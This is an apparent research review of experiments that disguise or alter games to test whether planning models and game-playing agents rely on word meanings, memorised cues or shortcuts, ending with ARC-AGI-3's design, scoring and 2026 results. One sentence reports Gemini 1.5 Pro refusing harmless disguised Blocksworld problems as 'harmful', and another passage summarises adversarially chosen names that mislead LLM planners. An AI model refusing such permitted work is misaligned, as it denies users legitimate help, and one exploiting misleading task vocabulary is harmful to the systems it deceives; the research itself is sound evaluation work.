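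Agents trained from scratch can ignore meaning even in a game made entirely of words. In a text adventure such as *Zork I*, the player reads a description of a room and types a command such as "move rug". In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) replaced every description and command with an arbitrary code, so that "move rug" became 0x3a04. Over 12 games, their agent averaged 21 per cent of the available points with words and 25 per cent with codes. In *Pentari*, its score almost doubled with codes.

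A person could hardly play the coded version. The agent could because it practised one game repeatedly and chose from a list of valid commands, so it could memorise which code earned points after which other code. When the researchers kept the words but cut each description down to the name of the location, the agent's average fell to 12 per cent. The agent needed to tell situations apart, and the codes were enough for that. Word meanings can still help such agents. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), an agent of the same type scored 29 per cent more when it had word meanings and codes together.

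### When an expectation costs points

Knowing what objects usually mean can also lower a player's score. Dubey and colleagues made another simple game with a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

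The random agent understood the game least but got the best score, presumably because it took a long time to bump into the princess and ran into the hidden rewards on the way. People assumed the princess was the goal, and the researchers had designed the game to make that assumption wrong. It was still a sensible assumption, since a princess at the far end of a platform game is nearly always the goal and nothing on the screen suggested otherwise.

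Anyone comparing people and machines on equal terms has to decide how to handle what people already know about the objects in a game. ARC-AGI-3 leaves cultural symbols out of its puzzle games, and one brain-imaging study included games that showed only colours.

### Blocksworld under other names

Language models have absorbed many such expectations from text. When a model plays through text, researchers can hide meanings by changing names.

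These experiments most often use Blocksworld, an old planning exercise in which a hand that can hold one block at a time stacks blocks on a table. The description lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, picking up a block requires an empty hand and nothing on top of the block. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading English words but keeps every rule the same.

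Dubey's players had to discover the rules by playing, so hiding the key's appearance took away information they needed. A renamed Blocksworld problem still states all the rules, so if a language model does worse on it, missing information can't be the reason. Renaming doesn't hinder a conventional planning program either. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the one run for comparison solved all 600 problems under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each.

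Early models did far worse on the disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested ordinary language models on problems with three to five blocks. The best model solved 62.6 per cent under the usual names, but none reached 5 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent even when given a translation back into the usual terms. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems, writing that doing so would be harmful, so its failure was unrelated to planning.

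OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3 per cent when the names were random strings, but the researchers had also switched to a more formal description, so the strings may not account for the whole difference. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the same model's score fell from 94 to 52 per cent in Logistics, a planning exercise about delivering packages.

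Partial renaming also lowers success. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5 per cent with no names replaced, 47.5 per cent with half replaced and 40 per cent with all replaced. It wrote more malformed or impossible actions as more names were replaced, but never refused. With only 40 problems, the overall fall is more reliable than the drop at each stage.

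The strongest recent models lose much less performance when names are hidden. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made 360 new tasks from eight planning domains and then replaced every name with a random string. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 steps.

| Model | All 360 tasks, real names | All 360 tasks, random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, real names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random strings |
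|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with real names and almost as many when the names were disguised. But it wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

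There is good evidence that the model can plan from the stated rules alone, without recognizing the original domain. Its written reasoning consistently named the original domain for Blocksworld, Sokoban and two others, and never did for the remaining four. If recognition explained the result, the disguise should have lowered the model's score far more on the four domains it did not name. Instead, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it named the domain and from 141 to 134 where it did not.

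Gemini 3 Pro also performed well when the game was disguised more thoroughly. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recast Blocksworld as a puzzle about rewriting a graph, a network of points and links. The model did somewhat worse in this form, which the researchers attributed to the unfamiliar format, but it occasionally solved graph puzzles that were harder than their Blocksworld equivalents.

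Random strings only remove the meaning of names, while misleading words replace it with a wrong one. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reports that language models planning directly solved no Blocksworld problems with either misleading words or gibberish. For the paper's own system, which combines a language model with other planning methods, misleading words were the hardest variant when the model was Qwen3-32B. They made the model's reasoning so much longer that the system needed a higher limit on reasoning length.

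Names chosen to mislead an agent may lower its success far more than random names do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) used a small grid task in which the agent picks up a key and unlocks a door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with the usual names, 73 per cent with random English words and 14 per cent with names optimised to mislead. The success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

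Yet the models could mostly say what the misleading names stood for. On a simpler task from the same collection, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the original meanings when asked, and it planned well once its translations replaced the misleading names in the description. Knowing what a word stands for in a task and continuing to use that meaning while planning are evidently different abilities. The models tested are older and the names were chosen to mislead them, so the figures don't predict how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do, or how any model would handle names that just happen to be unusual.

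*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful action names in its benchmark, on the grounds that obfuscated names would test symbol manipulation instead of the natural-language planning that people claim these agents can do. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can plan a hospital's deliveries, where things have their usual names. But renaming is still useful for learning how the agent plans, because a model that needs the word "stack" is doing something other than following the rules it was given.

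### Familiar games in disguise

In general game playing, programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language and have to play without further preparation. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models the rules of 35 such games, including chess and checkers. In the renaming experiment, the models had to work out the position after five given moves, which tests whether a model can follow rules, not whether it plays well.

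With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right in 73.4 per cent of cases. This fell to 64.3 per cent with random strings, 58.3 per cent with numbered placeholders and 52.3 per cent with ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". The researchers call the loss mild. That is fair for Gemini, especially with partial credit, where it did slightly better with random strings than with the original names, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which fell from 38.9 per cent to between 1.4 and 8.3 per cent.

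All four models gave the fewest fully correct answers with the ordinary nouns. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the nouns' everyday meanings interfered with following the rules, much as ice cream that kills hindered Dubey's players. Replacing the names with placeholders also hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro more as the sequence of moves got longer, lowering its score by 8.9 percentage points after one move and 18.1 points after ten.

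The models had something like the princess problem too. The written rules of a game called *farmers* leave out two that common sense would supply, so a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind already held. The two Gemini models predicted positions as though the missing rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. It had based its predictions on how such a game ought to work rather than on the rules as written.

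Tic-tac-toe allows a deeper disguise. The numbers 1 to 9 fit into a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Tic-tac-toe can be disguised as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Holding 2, 5 and 8, for example, corresponds to holding a diagonal, though the players see no grid. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, used this version, another with 5 added to each number, and a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. In the mildest disguise, they only renamed the markers and left out the game's name. For each version, they counted how often a model chose an optimal move.

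The disguises barely affected the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any version, and GPT-5.4 chose an optimal move at least 97 per cent of the time. Several smaller models did worse on particular versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 95.6 per cent on ordinary tic-tac-toe to 70.3 per cent on the river story, and GPT-5 nano fell from 88 to 78.5 per cent when 5 was added to each number. Many models did slightly better with the numbers 1 to 9 than on the ordinary board, perhaps because that puzzle is well known.

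The models often recognised tic-tac-toe despite the disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 98 per cent of its reasoning summaries for the river story. Once a model has recognised the game, it can use whatever it remembers about tic-tac-toe, so steady play doesn't prove that it worked the moves out. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are more informative, because with 5 added to the numbers it named the game in only about a quarter of its summaries, but 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign of reasoning during play. They also point out that a model may recognise a game without writing its name, so the rate of recognition could be higher.

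Renaming objects can give them new meanings. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a game in which an agent has to open locked doors. It can collect the keys one at a time or find two kinds of shard that combine into a machine that makes keys. The agent has to discover all this by acting, which makes the game closer to Dubey's than to Blocksworld. To stop the model from guessing, the researchers gave the objects arbitrary labels. They compared three kinds of label on Claude Opus, with 40 games for each kind.

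With pronounceable invented words such as "mifkand", Claude Opus won 24 games, but it imagined a fantasy world around the words. It wrote about a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault and a "wardbane" that destroys it, neither of which was in the game, and it made up victory messages. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it won no games because it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist. With single letters, it won 26 games and had neither problem.

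A difference of two wins in 40 means little, so judging by the score alone, invented words and single letters would have seemed to work equally well. Only the written reasoning showed that the model had based some of its play on things it had imagined about the game. The comparison had no version with ordinary names, so it doesn't show how much the labels hurt the model's performance overall.

Random strings were the least harmful new names in the general game playing study, but they ruined performance in Lomekwi. This may be partly because the models differed. The tasks also differed. A model that predicts a position is given all the rules and moves and answers once, while the agent in Lomekwi has to copy the strings correctly turn after turn. A poor result with random strings may therefore be due more to problems with copying and memory than to the loss of meaning.

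### What a drop or a steady score can mean

If hiding a cue makes a player do worse, and the new version is no harder in other ways, then the player was using the cue. This doesn't show that the player needs it. People who could no longer recognise the key took more than twice as long, but they still learned what the blocks did and opened the door.

A steady score is harder to interpret, because three different kinds of player can get one. The curiosity-based agent and the agent in the text adventures were unaffected because they had never learned what the objects or words meant outside the game. A language model may be unaffected because it has recognised a famous game under its new names. Or it may work from the rules in a way that doesn't depend on names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have done in the four planning domains it never identified.

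Other evidence can help show whether an agent lacks priors or has recognized the original game. An agent without priors typically needs far more practice than people do, such as 4 million inputs for a game that people finish in a minute. Recognition is less likely if the game is new or heavily disguised, and if the model's reasoning never mentions the original. But a missing name is weak evidence by itself, and researchers usually cannot search all of a model's training data.

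The results also depend on what researchers measure. Dubey's experiments mostly measured how long people took, whereas most renaming experiments measure how often language models succeed. If success had been the only measure, the people who persisted with the masked game would have looked unaffected too. The language models' extra work shows up in the length of their reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 in the river story, with no loss in the quality of its moves. Some of the extra tokens must have gone into arithmetic that the ordinary board doesn't require. Still, succeeding with more effort is roughly what people did when the key became a coloured block, unlike the curiosity-based agent, for which the disguised game was no harder than the original.

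## Experiments that change a game after an agent has learned it

Dubey's players and the curiosity-based agent started each redrawn game as beginners. Researchers can also train an agent to master the original game, then change something and test the agent on the new version without further training. If its score drops sharply, the agent was probably relying on something the change removed.

A collapse in performance is hard to interpret when the new version is harder, because a good player might do worse on it too. Blüml and colleagues therefore test agents mainly on simplifications, which are versions on which people should do at least as well as before. For example, removing the spikes from the key-and-door game would only help a person who wants the key in order to open the door, but an agent that uses the spikes as a landmark might walk straight past the key. A player with a human-like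 process would probably not fail on a simplification, so failure is strong evidence that the agent lacks such a process. Success is much weaker evidence that it has one, since it shows only that the agent did not depend on the spikes.

### The opponent's paddle in *Pong*

In *Pong*, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, and the final score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The computer's paddle follows the ball closely. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of more than 0.99 between the height of the paddle and the height of the ball. An agent that copies the height of its opponent's paddle will therefore usually be in the right place to return the ball. The paddle may also be easier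 to follow than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

The researchers found this shortcut in an agent they had built to be readable. The agent receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and picks an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In *Pong*, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents fell to the level of random play.

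The ordinary agents' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, did not reveal that an agent might be using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch, but couldn't show what the agent was using each object for. An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), mapped a *Pong* agent that beat the computer more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, that agent attended to little besides its own paddle. The two sets of maps thus suggested quite different strategies for strong *Pong* agents, and neither revealed this use of the opponent's paddle.

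Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might itself lower a network's score. Another variation avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it whenever the ball is heading for the agent. The opponent's paddle then no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs it. Blüml and colleagues found that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 in this variation. The score of IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6. IMPALA evidently relied much less on the opponent's paddle, though it was a weaker player to begin with.

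Other researchers had suspected the shortcut earlier. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that trained against an opponent that always followed the ball. They often reached 21 points, but they did no better than random play when they faced a person or an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached. The paper suggests that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position.

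Agents can learn *Pong* without this clue. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their agents learned to play both the ordinary game and the one with an invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to return. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that DQN normally perfects a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent cannot return, and that changing how the opponent behaved during training made DQN's play more robust.

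### Memorised key presses

The 2017 analysis attributed its odd map to determinism, because an agent hardly needs to watch the ball and the opponent if they always move in the same way. The Brute, a memorising program, certainly benefited from exact repetition until Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. In *Beam Rider*, as in *Asterix*, sticky actions hurt the Brute far more than DQN. The Brute's average score fell from 1,132 to 428 points, while DQN's fell only from 4,687 to 4,552.

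*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores in its experiments, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still beat DQN. Sticky actions therefore make memorised key presses much less useful without changing how learning agents rank against each other.

Sticky actions do not stop an agent from using the shortcut in *Pong*, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball whether or not a key press repeats. Blüml and colleagues used sticky actions in both training and testing, so memorised action sequences are unlikely to explain the collapses they found.

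### Seventeen games with something changed

In a May 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari, a tool introduced in 2024 for altering Atari games. By then it contained more than 220 variations. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers overwrite values in the console's memory while a game runs. To freeze the *Pong* opponent, for example, they read the ball's direction from one memory cell and keep writing the paddle's old height into another.

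The experiments used six standard deep reinforcement learning agents: DQN, three of its descendants, IMPALA and PPO. Each had trained for 200 million frames on the original version of a game. The tests covered 17 games and 32 variations.

The researchers also recruited people online to check whether the variations were really no harder. Each person was assigned one of 15 games, practised it for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble. This left 128, or eight or nine per game. (The paper's main text also mentions 134 people and 30 variations, but its appendix supports 128 and 32.)

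To compare players with very different scores, the researchers calculated a relative change:

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play on the same version. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of *Pong*. DQN's margin over random play therefore fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86 per cent. IMPALA's change was −10 per cent.

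The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variation, for eight of the 15 games.

| Game | What changed | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Opponent freezes as the ball approaches the player | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Freeway* | The cars on the road stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| *Boxing* | The player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
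| *Breakout* | Paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move three pixels sideways | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Frostbite* | Ice floes line up and stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| *Bank Heist* | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | A different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

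People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their performance fell by about 5 per cent in *Bank Heist*, where the extra police cars chase the player but each robbery is also worth more, and by 37 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the *Ms. Pac-Man* players were tired or had learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people had learned a shortcut too, though DQN's performance fell by 90 per cent in the same test.

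IMPALA held up best of the standard agents, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten is *Bowling*, where its score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss under the formula because random play scored about 90 on the variation. The other nine are clearer losses, and IMPALA scored zero in four of them.

*Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, shows how much the result can depend on the exact change. In one variation with stationary cars, IMPALA did slightly better than before, while PPO fell from 31 to about 8. In another, PPO rose to 39 and IMPALA fell to 11. Testing only one of these variations would have made one agent seem able to adapt and the other unable to.

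Agents sometimes benefited from simplifications, too. When the flying enemies in *StarGunner* stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000.

### People had more to go on

The people had seen roads, balls and boxers all their lives, and they knew that cars can stop and that changing a boxer's colour doesn't change the rules. Each agent had been trained only on the pixels of one game. Nothing in DQN's training favoured tracking the ball over tracking the opponent's paddle, since both earned the same points. This difference in experience may explain why the agents failed, but it doesn't justify inferring human-like play from a high score. It matters more for claims about what deep reinforcement learning can ever achieve, because agents with broader experience might do better.

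The test also favoured people. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with a variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Further training might not have helped the agents much, though, since 15 minutes is only about 54,000 frames. People could also read about the game first. The sample instruction screen for *Freeway* includes the rules, the controls and a notice that all the cars are stopped. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in *Frostbite*, but it could easily explain the small gains in *Breakout* or *Pong*.

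Relative changes also don't show how well anyone was playing. DQN's score of −15 against the frozen opponent was about what people scored in ordinary *Pong*. On the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, DQN, IMPALA and the human players all scored between 600 and 700 points. In *Boxing*, people did slightly worse than random play on both versions, so their "improvement" means very little. Several of the agents' large drops took them from far above these players to roughly the same level, but the drops to zero in *Frostbite* and *Bank Heist* did not.

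IMPALA also stayed above the usual human reference on average across the variations. That reference comes from professional testers, who play much better than the people in this study. IMPALA clearly still played some of the changed games well. But an average can hide complete failures in others, and this one includes only the middle half of the results.

Some variations remove a way to score points as well as changing a cue. Random play earned about 70 points in ordinary *Seaquest* and none once the enemies were removed, so the enemies must be a source of easy points. An agent that scores nothing without them may have learned to shoot enemies very well and have nothing left to shoot, which is a different failure from losing track of a ball. The same problem arises in *Kangaroo*.

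Blüml and colleagues define the "intelligence" in their title narrowly, as the ability to adapt to such simplifications. Under that definition, the agents are far from human. The results show that an agent can score much higher than ordinary players while depending on details that those players don't need, but the results don't support a broader ranking of people and machines.

### Giving agents objects instead of pixels

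If agents fail because they receive only pixels, giving them the positions of objects might help. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received objects in various forms. One received only plain shapes marking where each object was on the screen. This agent scored 96 both before and after the player's boxer was turned red, while PPO working from ordinary pixels fell from 99 to −1. It still scored 12 with the *Pong* opponent frozen, but almost nothing when the ice floes in *Frostbite* stood still. Other object-based agents also generally coped well with new colours but much less well with changed rules. The agents with readable decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games.

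How the agent receives an object's position matters as well. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents each object's position relative to the player instead of its position on the screen. If the whole scene shifts by an amount $b$, the shift cancels out:

$$(p_{\text{object}} + b) - (p_{\text{player}} + b) = p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{player}}$$

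The agent therefore receives the same input wherever the scene appears. When the researchers shifted the picture, an agent given relative positions kept almost all of its performance. The same kind of network given screen positions lost 50 per cent, and PPO working from pixels lost 88 per cent. The agent with relative positions did not have to learn that a shifted scene is the same scene, because its designers had built that in.

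On ten HackAtari variations, the agent with relative positions lost 4 per cent and the one with screen positions lost 30 per cent. PPO working from pixels lost only 7 per cent, but this result is not directly comparable with the collapses of 2025, because the set of variations was partly different and the researchers measured losses from the lowest possible score instead of from random play. In Blüml's study, PPO fell from 99 to 57 in *Boxing* when the two boxers swapped places. That is a loss of 43 per cent measured from random play, but only 21 per cent from the lowest possible score of −100. A reported percentage loss therefore means little without the list of changes and the method of scoring.

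The problem persists. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games did worse on most variations, including simplified versions and versions that changed only the graphics. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret. They also suggest randomising the games' appearance and rules during training, which their faster software makes practical.

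Such variety should help most when it breaks the regularity that an agent would exploit. An agent trained on a thousand differently coloured versions of *Pong* could still follow the opponent's paddle if the opponent always followed the ball. Blüml and colleagues point out that generating many different levels doesn't necessarily prevent such shortcuts, and the moved coin in the game *CoinRun* is a well-known example.

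### The same test for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually hasn't trained on one version of a game for millions of steps, so researchers have no obvious original to change. They can still make a task easier and see whether the agent does better. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested a model called Luna on small games that it played through a computer interface. Simplifying the controls without changing the games raised its pass rate from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent. Giving it the rules in advance also helped. It passed 15 per cent of real-time tasks at the easiest level and 1 per cent at the hardest.

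Luna's results improved with simplification, as people's mostly did in HackAtari. But Luna had not first mastered the harder version, so this is weaker evidence against shortcuts than it seems. A closer test would let a language-model agent practise a game until it played well, and then change one detail. This may be difficult with current agents. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that language agents' gains over repeated games were noisier and less durable than people's.

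Text a model has read can also have the same effect as earlier training. This seems to have happened when the Gemini models followed rules that were missing from *farmers*. Removing one rule from a well-known game could test whether a model also does this during play, provided that people who know the game have no trouble with the new version.

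## ARC-AGI-3: new games that rely only on basic human knowledge

If researchers change one rule of a well-known game, a language model can still use everything it has read about the other rules. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) avoided this problem by making new games. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 of them.

The idea goes back to François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes his 2019 proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs a particular task. Agent57 needed 41 years' worth of play to pass the human reference on *Skiing*, so by that measure it is a poor learner, whatever its final score.

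The foundation's two earlier benchmarks used static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept the test puzzles private but came to believe that models had trained on huge numbers of similar ones. Part of its evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those labels match the benchmark's colour code, but models receive the grids as digits, and the prompt gave neither the code nor the benchmark's name.

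The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, which involves a small risk of leaks, and another 55 for its annual competition.

### What the designers removed and what they kept

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In ls20, for example, the player has to work out that a symbol must go through several transformations on its way across a map before it fits its destination.

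The designers built the games to require only core knowledge, the basic expectations that psychologists find in infants. Players may need to know that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also keep the games' working titles secret, because a title might give away the goal.

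They also had a test for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The games still have much of the structure that designers usually build in. The first level of each game is a tutorial, so easy that random play sometimes completes it (about once in 355 tries in ls20). Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and each ends in a definite win. So a player is right to expect the first level to teach something useful. People learn to expect this from other games, and a language model could have learned it from reading about them.

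### Testing the games on people

Members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received no game-specific instructions and had one attempt at each game. The foundation recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished every level. When too few did, the designers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised the game.

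ARC Prize says people solved 100 per cent of the games. The testers collectively did, but most individual attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Of the 342 attempts at these games, 145, or 42 per cent, reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. An agent that finishes every game has therefore done better than a typical tester.

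The 100 per cent figure is also a result of selection, because the foundation dropped or revised any game that people couldn't finish. It had no similar rule to keep games that machines could finish. The early gap between people and models was real, but it was measured on games selected so that people could finish them.

### How the score works

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. For each level it completes, the basic rule is:

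$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the ratio is one half and the level score is 25 per cent. An agent that took 100 actions would get 1 per cent. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median, since by then it could earn at most 4 per cent for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for any length of time between them.

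Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the tutorial is worth 1/21 of the score and the last level 6/21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first five levels but takes twice as many actions on the sixth scores (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or about 79 per cent, for the game. If it never finishes the sixth level, it scores 15/21, or about 71 per cent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

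ARC Prize originally used the second-best tester on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median tester because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. The median covers only people who completed the level, so on a hard level it reflects only a few players. ARC Prize estimated that its scoring changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, but a strong agent could gain far more. If the second-best tester took 8 actions and the median tester took 10, an agent that takes 10 gets 100 per cent for the level when measured against the median tester, but would get 64 per cent against the second-best.

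ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one poorly played level wouldn't spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. The announcement and the text of *ARC-AGI-3* both give the cap as 115 per cent, but the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132 per cent.

Under either version, speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others but not for an unfinished level, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. With a cap of 115 per cent, an agent that earns the maximum on the first five of six levels can use 26 per cent more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100 per cent. With the printed formula, it could use more than twice the baseline. ARC Prize's explanation that 100 per cent means at least matching the median on every level is therefore a little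 too strong.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The first agents to make progress did so mostly by trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a competition on a few early games. The winning entry, from the company Tufa Labs, learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. It used about 256,000 actions, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. ARC Prize concluded that some of these games were too easy to solve by random search. For the full benchmark, it aimed for games in which random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

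At the launch in March 2026, no frontier model scored more than 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, but scores rose quickly after that.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
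| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Each figure is the model's best reported score with that harness.

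Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't specify the harness. Its 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an adapter score, since the model did much worse on the standard harness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the standard score as 79 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as 81.2 per cent. By either figure, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, though GPT-6.2 Astra does better with the adapter.

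Not every recent model can do this. Claude Haiku 5.5, which ARC Prize listed in October, scored 61.3 per cent on the older, static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at inferring a rule from examples is evidently not enough when the model also has to find the examples by acting.

Smaller systems have made progress too. In ARC Prize's competition, entrants must publish their code to win money. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56 per cent. Nobody won the grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists as $700,000 for a score of 100 per cent. Tufa Labs had replaced its near-random player of 2025. In June, ARC Prize had given the company a prize for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs.

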